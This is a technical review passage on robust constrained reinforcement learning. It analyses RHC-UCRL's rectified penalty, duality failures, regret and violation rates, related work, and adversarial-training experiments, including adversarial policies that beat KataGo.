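In a standard primal-dual method, a single adversary would minimise the Lagrangian. At λ = 1, the fast policy's Lagrangian is 5 + (1 − 2) = 4 on ice and 2 + (4 − 2) = 4 in wind, so the minimum is 4. This is too high because a single adversary can't combine the low return in wind with the low utility on ice. Taking the worst return and the worst utility separately gives 2 + (1 − 2) = 1. The slow policy gets 1.5 + (3 − 2) = 2.5, which is below 4, so a planner using the single adversary chooses the unsafe fast policy.

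Adjusting the multiplier λ doesn't help. Against the single adversary, the fast policy scores the smaller of 5 − λ and 2 + 2λ, and the slow policy scores 1.5 + λ. The dual method chooses the λ that makes the better of the two scores as low as possible. That happens at λ = 0, where the fast policy scores 2 and safety has no effect on the score.

### Why duality fails

Separate worst cases remove this error, but primal-dual methods also rely on *strong duality*: the best return in the constrained problem must equal the Lagrangian's maximum over policies, minimized over the Lagrange multiplier. In an ordinary constrained problem with a Slater constant above zero, strong duality holds because the agent can mix any two policies and get a mixture of their returns and utilities. Against an adversary, each policy has its own worst case, so mixing two policies may not give a mixture of their worst-case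 returns and utilities.

Wang, Miao and Zou (2022) showed in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the usual proof of strong duality fails for ambiguity sets. A policy determines how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there, and the proof needs the set of visit frequencies that policies can produce to be convex. The set is convex without an adversary, but it may not be if each policy is paired with its worst model. Ganguly and colleagues cite the paper as having shown that strong duality generally fails, which overstates the result, because strong duality could still hold without this proof.

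Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, settled that question with an example in which the two values differ. The agent receives a return of 1 per step in the first of two states and a utility of 1 per step in the second. In the first state, it can stay or try to move to the second, and the adversary sets the probability of success between 25% and 75%. From the second state, the agent always goes back to the first. A high probability is worst for the return and a low one is worst for the utility, so no single probability is worst for both.

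Suppose each step counts half as much as the one before, and the agent must guarantee a utility of 0.1. By the formulas of Ma and colleagues, the best policy tries to move about 42% of the time and guarantees a return of 1.727, while the dual value is 1.755. (Their own numerical illustration demands a utility of 1, but no policy in the example can guarantee more than 2/9.)

The gap is small here, and the agent can close it by choosing at random between two policies before each episode. If it always tries to move in 45% of episodes and never tries to in the rest, it guarantees a utility of 0.1 and a return of 1.755. Strong duality therefore depends on which policies the agent may use. RHC-UCRL uses deterministic policies, which don't allow this random choice.

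### The rectified penalty

Ganguly and colleagues replace the Lagrangian with a *rectified penalty*:

maximise over π [ min over π̄ of ( J_r(f, π, π̄) − λ·[b − J_u(f, π, π̄)]₊ ) ]

The penalty is λ times the shortfall in utility, and a surplus adds nothing to the score. In the example, the fast policy scores 5 − λ on ice and 2 in wind, and the slow policy scores 1.5 in both. At λ = 1, the fast policy's worst score is 2, so the planner picks it. The planner switches to the slow policy when λ exceeds 3.5. At λ = 10, for example, the fast policy scores −5 on ice.

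The formula still has only one adversary, although Ganguly and colleagues say that the penalty decouples the reward and constraint problems. The formula works because a safe policy incurs no penalty against any adversary, so its score equals its robust value. An unsafe policy incurs a penalty against at least one adversary, and if λ is large enough, that adversary determines the policy's score.

The required λ depends on the problem. If the fast policy had a utility of 1.99 on ice, its shortfall would be only 0.01, and λ would have to exceed 350. In general, let R_max be the highest possible return in an episode, and suppose no return is negative. A policy with a worst-case shortfall of v has a penalized score of at most R_max − λ·v, while the best safe policy scores at least 0. The policy with the highest penalized score therefore has a shortfall of at most R_max/λ. Its robust value is at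 least that of the best safe policy, because the penalty can only lower a score and the safe policy incurs none.

In an ordinary constrained problem, a fixed λ is enough. By the blending argument, giving up v of utility can raise the return by at most (R_max/ζ)·v, so any λ above R_max/ζ makes the penalty for a violation larger than the gain. This argument fails with an adversary because the violation happens on ice, where the return may be far higher than the return in wind, which sets the policy's robust value.

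### RHC-UCRL and its stated bounds

RHC-UCRL (Robust Hallucinated Constrained Upper-Confidence RL) applies the penalty to the optimistic and pessimistic estimates that RH-UCRL computes, with one pair for the return and one for the utility. In each episode it picks

πₜ = argmax over π of [ min over π̄ of ( J_rᵒ(π, π̄) − λ·[b − J_uᵒ(π, π̄)]₊ ) ]

π̄ₜ = argmin over π̄ of ( J_rᵖ(πₜ, π̄) − λ·[b − J_uᵖ(πₜ, π̄)]₊ )

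The rest of the episode runs as in RH-UCRL, and at λ = 0 the two algorithms are the same. The agent is now optimistic about every policy's safety as well as its return, so it will try a manoeuvre that might be safe but isn't certain to be. The two optimistic estimates may rely on different plausible dynamics, such as weak brakes for a fast arrival and strong brakes for a safe one, but each is still a valid upper bound on the quantity it estimates.

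The theorem sets λ = T^κ, with κ between 0 and 1/2. With high probability,

R_T = O( (L_r + λ·L_u) · β_T^H · C^H · H^(3/2) · √(T·Γ_T) )

V_T = O( L_u · β_T^H · C^H · (1 + α) · H^(3/2) · √(T·Γ_T) )

L_u limits how fast the utility can change, and the other symbols are the same as in the RH-UCRL bound. R_T measures regret against the best policy that is safe against every adversary. An unsafe policy can therefore have negative regret, as the fast policy does (1.5 − 2 = −0.5), so low regret is weak evidence of a good policy unless V_T is also low.

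The bound keeps the exponential factor C^H and the assumptions behind it. The utility must now also satisfy the smoothness condition. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the Pendulum test that Ganguly and colleagues ran, because the cost there jumps from 0 to 1 at a fixed height.

### What the lemmas imply about the rates

Unlike the regret of RH-UCRL, the violation bound doesn't grow with √T, because α isn't a constant. The lemmas used to prove the theorem show this.

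The first lemma limits the violation that the agent expects on its optimistic estimates. The best safe policy is also safe under these estimates and scores at least 0. The agent's choice scores at least as much, so by the argument above its optimistic shortfall is at most R_max/λ. (Ganguly and colleagues include a constant above 2, which this argument doesn't need.)

The second lemma adds the error of the optimistic estimate:

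violation in episode t ≤ R_max/λ + [ J_uᵒ(πₜ, π̄ₜ) − J_u(f, πₜ, π̄ₜ) ]

The bracket is a width term, which shrinks as the model improves. (One step of the printed proof compares absolute values, where the inequality can fail. It holds for the positive parts, which are all the lemma needs.)

The third lemma bounds the regret in an episode by the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic returns plus λ times the same gap for utility. The factor L_r + λ·L_u comes from this sum. A larger λ makes the agent safer but raises the regret bound, because the score multiplies every error about safety by λ.

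Adding up the lemmas from Ganguly and colleagues over T episodes with λ = T^κ gives a violation of order T^(1−κ) + √T and regret of order T^(1/2+κ), ignoring β, Γ and the constants. They don't write out these rates themselves.

| κ | Violation | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | T^0.9 | T^0.6 |
| 0.25 | T^0.75 | T^0.75 |
| 0.4 | T^0.6 | T^0.9 |

Both are sublinear for every κ in the allowed range, but no choice gives √T for either. The best balance is T^(3/4) for both.

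This is hard to see in the theorem because it is contained in α, the ratio of the allowance R_max/λ to the width term. As the model improves, the width term shrinks and α grows, and α would be infinite if the model were perfect. Suppose the allowance is 0.5. When the width term falls from 5 to 0.05, α rises from 0.1 to 10. The product of the width term and 1 + α therefore falls only from 5.5 to 0.55, and it can never fall below the allowance of 0.5.

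The condition that Ganguly and colleagues give for sublinear regret is also slightly too weak. They require β_T^H·√Γ_T to grow more slowly than √T, as for RH-UCRL. Because this term is multiplied by λ = T^κ, it must grow more slowly than T^(1/2−κ). The linear and squared-exponential kernels still satisfy this stricter condition.

For a fifty-step episode with rewards up to 1, R_max is 50. If the designer plans for 10,000 episodes and sets κ = 1/4, λ is 10 and the allowance is 5 units of utility per episode, a tenth of the maximum. It falls to 0.5 only if the designer plans for 100 million episodes. In their tests on CartPole and Pendulum, the researchers fixed λ at 30 and 50. With a fixed λ, the allowance per episode never shrinks, so the total violation allowed by the theory grows linearly with the number of episodes.

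Gaussian noise would help with the exponential factor, but not with κ. The noise argument for RH-UCRL applies to utility as well as return, and would give a regret of at most (1 + λ)·(2β_T/ν)·H^(3/2)·√(T·Γ_T).

### Violation against the worst adversary

The problem requires safety against every adversary, but V_T measures violations only against the adversary π̄ₜ that played. This adversary attacks the return and the constraint together, so it may not cause the worst violation. In the example with λ = 2, the fast policy scores 3 on ice and 2 in wind. The adversary plays wind, the utility is 4, and the recorded violation is 0, although ice would have caused a violation of 1.

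The paper doesn't bound this hidden part, but a short argument does. Let π̄ᵘ be the adversary that does the most damage to the utility of πₜ. Since π̄ₜ minimises the pessimistic penalised score, its score is no higher than that of π̄ᵘ. Their pessimistic returns differ by at most R_max, so their penalties can't differ by much more in the wrong direction:

λ·[b − J_uᵖ(πₜ, π̄ᵘ)]₊ ≤ λ·[b − J_uᵖ(πₜ, π̄ₜ)]₊ + R_max

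Dividing by λ shows that the worst adversary adds at most a further R_max/λ to the pessimistic shortfall. The true utility is never below the pessimistic one, so together with the second lemma this gives

worst-case violation in episode t ≤ 2·R_max/λ + [ J_uᵒ(πₜ, π̄ₜ) − J_uᵖ(πₜ, π̄ₜ) ]

The cumulative worst-case violation therefore grows at the same rate as V_T, with a larger constant. In the example, the returns on ice and in wind differ by 3, so at λ = 2 the hidden violation can be at most 1.5, and its actual value is 1.

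The learner can use the same score to check the safety of any single policy. If the pessimistic penalised score of πₜ against π̄ₜ is s, then the robust value of πₜ is at least s and its worst-case violation is at most (R_max − s)/λ. With R_max = 50, λ = 100 and s = 30, the violation can't exceed 0.2. Like the rest of the theory, the check assumes a calibrated model and exact planning.

The T^(3/4) rate comes from using one adversary with a penalty and is not inherent to the problem. The learner could instead pick the policy with the highest optimistic robust return among those whose optimistic robust utility is at least b, and run it twice, once against the adversary that minimises the pessimistic return and once against the one that minimises the pessimistic utility. The RH-UCRL proof then applies to each run separately, so both the regret and the worst-case violation are of order √T, again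 leaving out β and Γ, and neither bound contains λ. However, the learner needs two episodes per policy and has to solve a planning problem with a hard constraint, which is much harder than a penalty to handle with the gradient methods that RHC-UCRL uses in practice.

### Constraints with ambiguity sets

Most earlier work on robust constraints uses ambiguity sets, so the constraint must hold for every model in the set.

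Wang and colleagues keep the primal-dual approach. Earlier heuristics evaluated a policy under its worst model and then improved it as if that model were fixed, but the worst model changes with the policy, so this step can make the policy worse. Their method instead follows the true gradient of the Lagrangian, which contains two robust values. It takes on the order of ε⁻⁴ steps to get within about ε of a stationary point, and the resulting policy violates the constraint by at most 2ε if the Lagrange multiplier stays below its upper limit. At a stationary point, small changes to the policy bring no improvement, but the return may still be far from the best. In tests on small grid problems, the method met the constraint in the worst case, while a non-robust method did not.

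In *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) avoid adding two worst cases together, so their method doesn't need strong duality. They set a target for the return and treat it as one more constraint. A subroutine looks for the policy whose largest shortfall on any constraint is smallest. If that shortfall is zero, the target is achievable and the search raises it. Otherwise, the search lowers it. In the example with ice and wind, a target of 1 is achievable with the slow policy. A target of 2 isn't, since the slow policy misses it by 0.5 and the fast one misses the utility constraint by 1. Repeatedly halving the interval between 1 and 2 leads to 1.5. According to Ma and colleagues, the method needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ steps to come within ε of the best safe policy.

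Ma and colleagues' algorithm, RRPO, drops the outer search but still keeps a target for the return. If the current policy meets every constraint and the target within a tolerance, RRPO moves the target to the policy's return. If the policy violates a safety constraint, the next step improves the utility for that constraint. If only the return falls short, the next step improves the return. After T steps, the error in both return and constraint is of order 1/√T + c, where c is the largest distance between two models in the ambiguity set. Apart from c, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of ε⁻² steps.

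The term c doesn't shrink with more computation. The first version of the paper left it out, and a reader's question during open review exposed the mistake. For a simulator with slightly wrong friction, c is small. When a driver may either yield or block, the two outcomes hardly overlap and c is close to its maximum of 1, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Ganguly and colleagues report that a 2025 paper by Ganguly, Ghosh and two others also avoids the search and has better guarantees on the number of steps.

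In one grid world, a short path to the goal runs beside dangerous squares, and a longer one avoids them. Every move succeeds during training, but the agent sometimes slips during testing. With a small c, RRPO learned the longer path, while the version without robustness learned the short one.

### Adversaries that change the scores but not the dynamics

In another line of work, the adversary changes the rewards or the constraints from one episode to the next, while the transition probabilities stay fixed. For example, a delivery robot might face changing prices on a fixed map. The learner doesn't control this adversary, and its performance is compared with that of the best safe policy in hindsight.

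If the adversary changes only the rewards, the learner can do as well as in an ordinary problem. The learner in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) even satisfies the constraint in every episode, provided that it starts with a policy known to be safe. When a promising new policy might exceed the cost limit, the learner chooses at random between the two policies, with probabilities that keep the expected cost within the limit. Suppose the limit is 10, the safe policy has an expected cost of at most 6, and the new one might have an expected cost as high as 14. Choosing each with probability 1/2 keeps the overall expected cost at or below 10. This guarantee averages over the random choice, so in about half of these episodes the learner runs a policy that may well exceed the limit.

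Let d be the margin by which the starting policy meets the constraint, and ρ the largest margin that any policy achieves. An earlier method has regret of order √T/d, which is high if the starting policy is only just safe. Zuo and Stradi first search for a policy with a margin of at least ρ/2, which takes on the order of 1/(d·ρ) episodes, then use it as the fallback. Their regret is of order √T/ρ + 1/(d·ρ). For T = 1,000,000 episodes, d = 0.1 and ρ = 2, this is about 505 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. They prove that no safe algorithm can improve on this dependence on T, d and ρ. Allowing a few violations wouldn't help much. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) shows that an algorithm whose violation grows more slowly than √T must have regret of order √T/ρ on some problem.

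Choosing between policies with a coin flip could also make RHC-UCRL safer. If engineers had a policy that was safe against every adversary, the learner could randomly choose between it and a new policy, with the odds set so that the weighted average of their pessimistic worst-case utilities stayed above b. That average is a lower bound on the expected utility, so the expected utility would also stay above b whatever the adversary did. The regret would need a new analysis.

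Changing constraints are much harder to handle. In 2009, Mannor and colleagues proved that no learner can keep both regret and violation sublinear if an adversary chooses the constraints, even with a single state. The best policy in hindsight may violate the constraint in many episodes and make up for it in others, and the learner can't know in advance whether it will. This result doesn't apply to RHC-UCRL because its utility function and dynamics never change. Its benchmark policy must be safe against every adversary, and the learner chooses the adversary during training.

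One way to weaken the goal is to lower the benchmark. Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, compare the learner with a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best return possible without constraints. Here ρ is the margin by which some policy satisfies the constraints in every episode and every situation it visits. If ρ = 0.25, the fraction is a fifth. Regret against this benchmark and constraint violation both grow as √T, but safe episodes can cancel unsafe ones in the violation total. If the constraints come from a fixed distribution, the same algorithm's full regret and its violation without cancellation both grow as √T, even when no policy has any margin.

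Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, instead measure the total change in the constraints, C. They study repeated choices without states. If the learner sees the losses and costs of all options after each round, its regret and its violation without cancellation are of order √T + C over T rounds. If it sees only those of the option it chose, the regret bound becomes √T + C·√T. With a million rounds and C = 5,000, the first expression is 6,000 and the second is about 5 million, which is more than any learner could lose.

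| Work | What the adversary changes | Regret or error in return | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguly and colleagues, at κ = 1/4 | Next state, through its actions | T^(3/4) | T^(3/4) |
| Wang and colleagues | Transition model, within a set | Stationary point after ε⁻⁴ steps | 2ε |
| Kitamura and colleagues | Transition model, within a set | ε after ε⁻⁴ steps | ε |
| Ma and colleagues | Transition model, within a set | ε + c after ε⁻² steps | ε + c |
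| Zuo and Stradi | Rewards | √T/ρ + 1/(d·ρ) | None, in expectation |
| Stradi and colleagues, decision processes | Rewards and constraints | √T, against a fraction of the best return | √T, with cancellation |
| Stradi and colleagues, choices without states | Losses and constraints | √T + C | √T + C |

The rows with ambiguity sets count computing steps, while the others count episodes or rounds of play.

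### Is RHC-UCRL the first of its kind?

Ganguly and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first study of safety-constrained reinforcement learning in which an explicit adversary affects the dynamics. That claim is too broad, because several earlier papers study closely related problems.

*Provably Efficient Algorithms for Multi-Objective Competitive RL* (2021) studies a learner that tries to bring its average returns into a target set while an opponent influences both the next state and the returns. The paper notes that a constraint can be treated as an extra objective, so the target set could be all pairs with a return of at least 1.5 and a utility of at least 2. Because the target applies to averages over episodes, safe episodes can offset unsafe ones.

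*Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies a zero-sum Markov game with constraints and proves that regret and constraint violation both grow as √T. However, the two players have independent transition functions, so the game can't represent one player pushing the other into a bad state, such as a driver blocking another car's merge.

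*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (2023) is closer to the merging problem. Its adversary acts through the dynamics, and the paper treats attacks on safety separately from attacks on performance. Xiong and colleagues also apply their step-by-step constraints to zero-sum Markov games in an appendix.

A narrower version of the claim is easier to defend. RHC-UCRL has bounds on both robust regret and constraint violation without cancellation when the dynamics are continuous, unknown and jointly controlled by the agent and the adversary. None of these four papers is known to prove both bounds in this setting.

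## What the experiments show and how worst cases are tested

To measure a policy's robust value, researchers have to find the adversary that is worst for it. They usually freeze the agent's policy, train a new adversary against it and report the agent's return against this new adversary. The adversary from training isn't a good substitute, because the agent has already adapted to it.

### What a frozen-policy test can show

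The adversary used in testing may not find the most harmful policy. The agent's return against it is at least as high as against the worst possible adversary, so apart from random error, the test can overstate the robust value but not understate it.

The error can also reverse the ranking of two policies. In the earlier interval example, if the test adversaries find only move x, policy A looks better than B, although A's robust value is 1.5 lower.

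If the model is calibrated and the planning is exact, the robust value is at least RH-UCRL's pessimistic estimate and at most the test result. A test return clearly below the pessimistic estimate would therefore show that at least one of these assumptions is false. This would be an easy check on the theory, but Curi and colleagues didn't include it in their experiments.

### How strong Go programs lost to weak players

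Experiments with the board game Go show how much a test can miss. KataGo, the strongest public Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) kept KataGo's network fixed and trained adversaries that could query it on any position but couldn't see its weights.

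The first adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against a version that plays without looking ahead, by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while this could still change the result, and repeated the attack. The second adversary exploited a different weakness: it got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

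This adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched program when that program played without search. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. Against the unpatched program at ten million positions per move, it won 72%. Yet both adversaries lose to amateurs, because they are good only at exploiting KataGo.

If the researchers had stopped after their patch, they could have concluded that KataGo was now safe. Their results also depended on how well the adversary predicted KataGo's moves. Against the same version of KataGo, examining eight positions per move, the first adversary won 15% of games when it assumed that KataGo didn't search at all, and 88% when it simulated KataGo's search exactly.

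Finding the weakness took careful training. An untrained adversary loses every game against KataGo and learns little, so Wang and colleagues first trained their adversaries against older versions of the program and moved on to stronger ones as the win rate rose. They point out that self-play tends to remove the weaknesses that are easy to find. A short test is therefore least informative for a policy that has already trained against an adversary.

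*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested defences for the program. One added positions from the known attacks to the program's training games. Another alternated for several rounds between finding a new attack and training the program to resist it. Both defended programs withstood the original attack, but both were vulnerable to new ones. Go should be a favourable case for such training because, according to the paper, it has no fundamental trade-off between playing well normally and playing well under attack.

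### Optimism without an adversary

The 2020 experiments on H-UCRL tested optimistic exploration alone, without an adversary. Curi and colleagues compared H-UCRL with planning on the average prediction and with Thompson sampling, and varied the penalty for using the motors. A high penalty discourages exploration, because the agent is penalized for every movement before it finds any reward.

All three methods learned to swing the pendulum up when movement carried no penalty. At a penalty of 0.1, the average-case planner succeeded only some of the time. At 0.2, only H-UCRL succeeded. H-UCRL solved the task with both Gaussian processes and neural network ensembles, so its success doesn't depend on one type of model.

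Optimism made no difference on two robot-arm tasks, reaching for a target and pushing an object. Rewards in both tasks rise steadily as the arm gets closer, so even a planner that never explores on purpose gets useful feedback. When the researchers changed the reaching task to give a reward only near the target, H-UCRL did better, especially at high penalties. It also learned faster than the other methods on Half-Cheetah, the simulated running robot, even without a penalty.

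These results support the argument for optimism on tasks where reward is hard to find, but they don't show that optimism is worth the extra planning on every task.

### RH-UCRL on six simulated robots

In 2021, Curi and colleagues tested RH-UCRL on six standard simulated robots, including Half-Cheetah, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a pole balanced on a cart. They trained it for 200 episodes, repeated each experiment five times, and compared it with methods designed for each of the three kinds of adversary.

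They also removed parts of RH-UCRL to find out which ones matter. Such tests are called *ablations*.

| Method | Agent's planning | Adversary's planning | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| RH-UCRL | Optimistic | Pessimistic | The full method |
| BestResponse | Optimistic | Average prediction | Exploration by the adversary |
| MaxiMin-MB | Average prediction | Average prediction | Exploration by both players |
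| MaxiMin-MF | No model | No model | The learned model, when compared with MaxiMin-MB |
| H-UCRL | Optimistic | No adversary | Training with an adversary |

In the most general setting, the adversary pushed on parts of the robot's body, such as the torso or a foot. The rival methods were RARL, by Pinto and colleagues, and RAP, which trains against a population of adversaries. Both learn only from recent data, so the researchers gave them 1,000 episodes. They then froze every agent and trained a test adversary for 200 episodes with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard model-free algorithm.

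RH-UCRL had the best worst-case returns overall. The clearest result came from the pole-balancing task, where only RH-UCRL found a robust policy. BestResponse and RAP had learned to keep the pole up despite the adversaries they trained with, but they failed against the new adversary. Testing them only against the old adversaries would not have revealed this failure.

No method had the best average return on every robot. RH-UCRL mostly matched or beat H-UCRL on average returns too, although H-UCRL trains for ordinary conditions. Curi and colleagues suggest that the adversary helps the agent explore by pushing it into states it wouldn't otherwise visit.

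The low scores of RARL and RAP show that they learn slowly, but not that their policies would still be fragile with more data. The test adversary also had little time to learn. This probably exaggerates RH-UCRL's advantage over H-UCRL, because adversarial training tends to remove the weaknesses that are easiest to find. It can't easily explain RH-UCRL's lead over BestResponse and RAP, which also trained with adversaries.

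In the action-robust setting, the adversary interfered with the agent's controls (mixing parameter α = 0.3). RH-UCRL again matched or beat the other methods in most cases, and H-UCRL's returns dropped sharply in the worst case. But the ablations did better than before. Curi and colleagues think that when both players act through the same motors, the agent's exploration also shows what the adversary could do. If so, the adversary has less need to explore.

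### A sweep instead of a test adversary

In the parameter-robust setting, the adversary chose the robot's mass, usually between 0.001 and 2 times its normal value. Curi and colleagues tested each frozen policy by running it at a range of masses and plotting the returns, rather than training a test adversary.

Because the adversary chooses only one number, the mass, a fine enough sweep will find the worst case unless the return dips sharply between two tested masses. Sweeping is infeasible when the adversary picks a new force at every step, because ten possible forces over fifty steps give 10^50 sequences.

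RH-UCRL's returns stayed nearly constant across masses on every robot except the walker. H-UCRL, which had trained only at the normal mass, performed worse when the mass changed, most visibly on Half-Cheetah. The experiment also compared RH-UCRL with domain randomisation, which trains on random masses and maximises the average return, and EPOpt, which focuses on the worst share of the sampled masses. Both trained for 1,000 episodes.

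On the simulated pole-balancing task, BestResponse's adversary quickly settled on a small mass and never tried another. The agent learned to balance that light pole and did badly with others. The midpoint adversary in the interval example failed in the same way. This matters for the theory because the regret proof needs an adversary that tries moves whose effects are still uncertain.

On the hopper, the model-free MaxiMin-MF did better than the model-based MaxiMin-MB, although both had 200 episodes. Curi and colleagues suspect that the cause is the simulator's rule for ending episodes early. If an episode ends when the hopper falls, an agent that falls early collects few transitions per episode, perhaps too few to learn the dynamics but enough to improve a policy directly. This is a limitation of the neural-network implementation, not of the principle of optimism. Comparing methods by number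 of episodes can also be misleading, since 200 short episodes may contain less data than 20 long ones.

None of these experiments tests the regret bound. Computing robust regret requires the best achievable robust value, which nobody knows for these robots. The experiments also used ensembles of neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover. The results support the way RH-UCRL chooses policies for the agent and the adversary, but they can't confirm that regret grows at a rate of √T.

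### Adding a safety limit

Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested RHC-UCRL on two small tasks, CartPole and Pendulum. They compared it only with RH-UCRL, which maximises the return and ignores the constraint.

In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The adversary changes the speed of the cart and the rate at which the pole turns. The cost at each step is the cart's distance from the centre, and the limit on the total cost is 30. RHC-UCRL's reward approached the maximum of 500 after about 4,000 episodes, and its cost stayed below the limit. RH-UCRL's cost exceeded the limit from about episode 1,000 onward.

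RHC-UCRL also earned slightly more reward than RH-UCRL throughout. A constraint can't raise the best achievable reward, so the advantage must come from training. An episode ends if the cart runs too far from the centre, and the agent may learn to avoid this sooner with a penalty on distance than from the reward alone. The advantage may therefore be specific to tasks where staying safe also helps the agent earn reward.

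In Pendulum, the adversary changes the angle and rotation speed, and the agent incurs a cost of 1 whenever the pendulum drops below a height of 0.7. RHC-UCRL settled after about 1,000 episodes and kept its cost within the safe region. RH-UCRL earned more reward but was unsafe throughout.

A policy can earn more reward and also incur more cost, even though both signals favour an upright pendulum, because the reward depends on how far the pendulum leans, while the cost depends only on whether it is below the line. Suppose one policy always holds the pendulum at 40 degrees, and another keeps it upright 90% of the time and at 60 degrees for the rest. The average squared angle, in radians, is about 0.49 for the first and 0.11 for the second. If the reward penalises the squared angle, as in the standard version of the task, the second policy earns more, but its pendulum is below the line in a tenth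 of its steps, while the first policy's never is.

The experiments show that an agent with a penalty for violations can stay within a limit that an agent without the penalty exceeds, which is an easy test to pass. They don't compare the rectified penalty with a standard Lagrangian, so they provide no evidence for the claim that the rectified penalty handles two different worst cases better. They also don't test the method without optimism, so the contribution of optimism is unknown. Because Ganguly and colleagues chose λ by hand for each task, the experiments don't test their theorem's rule for setting it.

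They also don't describe any test against a newly trained adversary. The reported costs come from the adversary that trained alongside the agent, which may not be the most dangerous one, as the analysis of RHC-UCRL's violation bound showed. The pole-balancing policies that failed in 2021 had also seemed to perform well against their own training adversaries.

### Why alternating updates can fail

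Gradient updates by two players can circle around a solution without reaching it. Zhang, Hu and Başar showed in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that such updates can also make the controlled system itself unstable. This can happen even in a *linear-quadratic* problem, one of the simplest in control theory, where the next state is linear in the current state and both actions, and the cost is quadratic.

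In their example, the state x is a single number that the agent wants to keep near zero:

next x = 2.7·x − 0.45·u − 0.15·w

cost per step = x² + u² − 2.07·w²

The agent chooses u to lower the total cost. The adversary chooses w to raise it, but its objective includes a penalty for the force it uses. Both players respond in proportion to the state, with u = k·x and w = l·x, so every step multiplies x by 2.7 − 0.45k − 0.15l. If this factor is between −1 and 1, the state shrinks toward zero. If it is exactly −1 or 1, the state's magnitude stays constant, and beyond those limits it grows without bound. The equilibrium is near k = 5.5 and l = −0.88.

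Suppose training starts at k = 4.6 and l = 0, where the factor is 0.63 and the system is stable. The agent's policy then stays fixed while the adversary improves. Each stronger push does more damage than the penalty it adds for the adversary, so no best l exists. Once l falls below about −2.47, the factor exceeds 1 and the state grows without limit.

A better starting point doesn't solve the problem if the players take turns and each trains for too long. At k = 6.6, the adversary does have a best response, l = 2.56, and the system remains stable. But when the agent then trains against this fixed adversary, it keeps lowering k, because it learns to exploit this particular adversary instead of controlling the system. The adversary's force grows with the state, and under the cost formula that force reduces the agent's cost. At k = 3, the cost per step is about −3.6·x², so a larger state lowers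 the agent's cost. Below about k = 2.92, the state again grows without limit.

Zhang and colleagues used exact gradients, so noise didn't cause the failure. Their remedy follows the order of moves in the definition of robust value. After each small change to the agent's policy, they solve the adversary's problem again from a safe starting point. They prove that this method converges to the equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps. The initial policy must already limit the damage any adversary can do. If it doesn't, they first adjust it with a method from H-infinity control. After this adjustment, even simple updates of both players converged in their example.

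This result concerns the planner, not the principle behind RH-UCRL. In the experiments of Curi and colleagues, the adversary's forces were capped and episodes were finite, so the adversary couldn't do infinite damage. RH-UCRL also does most of its training inside the learned model, where an unstable update only wastes computing time. RARL trains on the system itself, so an unstable update could damage a real machine.

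### Attempts to make training more stable

Huang and colleagues blame part of the instability on the fact that each player's learning changes the other's problem. An ordinary gradient tells the agent how its return would change if the adversary stayed the same. Their method adds a second term for how the adversary would respond:

total change = direct effect of the agent's change + effect of the adversary's response

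They report more stable training in robot control and highway merging. The second term requires second derivatives, whose number grows with the square of the number of weights. A network with 10,000 weights has 100 million second derivatives, so large networks need approximations.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) takes another approach, called RACER. It identifies two causes of instability, one of which is that a strong adversary keeps knocking the robot over, and the agent learns little while the robot is on the ground. RACER therefore lowers the adversary's reward when the robot is already in a risky state, for example when its torso is too low.

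The other cause is in SAC, the algorithm that trains both players. SAC uses two critics and takes the lower of their estimates to avoid overrating an action. When an adversary interferes, the estimates differ more, so the lower one falls further below their average. For example, if the average is 7, SAC uses 6.5 when the estimates are 7.5 and 6.5, but 4 when they are 10 and 4. RACER adds a penalty for large differences between the estimates.

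In the paper's tests, the frozen agents faced newly trained adversaries, with five runs per method. The table gives the average returns and standard deviations. MixedNE-LD, CAT and QARL are earlier attempts to improve on RARL.

| Method | Walker | Hopper | Cheetah | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 498 ± 1 |
| MixedNE-LD | 233 ± 42 | 135 ± 215 | 227 ± 54 | 238 ± 180 |
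| CAT | 229 ± 24 | 144 ± 71 | 193 ± 14 | 301 ± 21 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498 ± 1 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 499 ± 0.3 |

RACER has the highest average on all four tasks, but with five runs, its lead over the next-best method could be due to chance. On the hopper, its standard deviation is as large as its average. The 2017 method RARL beats MixedNE-LD and CAT on every task, which suggests that stability has improved slowly despite the number of proposed fixes.

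The paper also measured returns without an adversary while changing physical properties such as mass and friction. On CartPole, RACER averaged about 301 under these changes, compared with 499 against the trained adversary. The adversary could push on the system but couldn't change its physical properties, so its worst case reduced returns less than an average change in those properties did.
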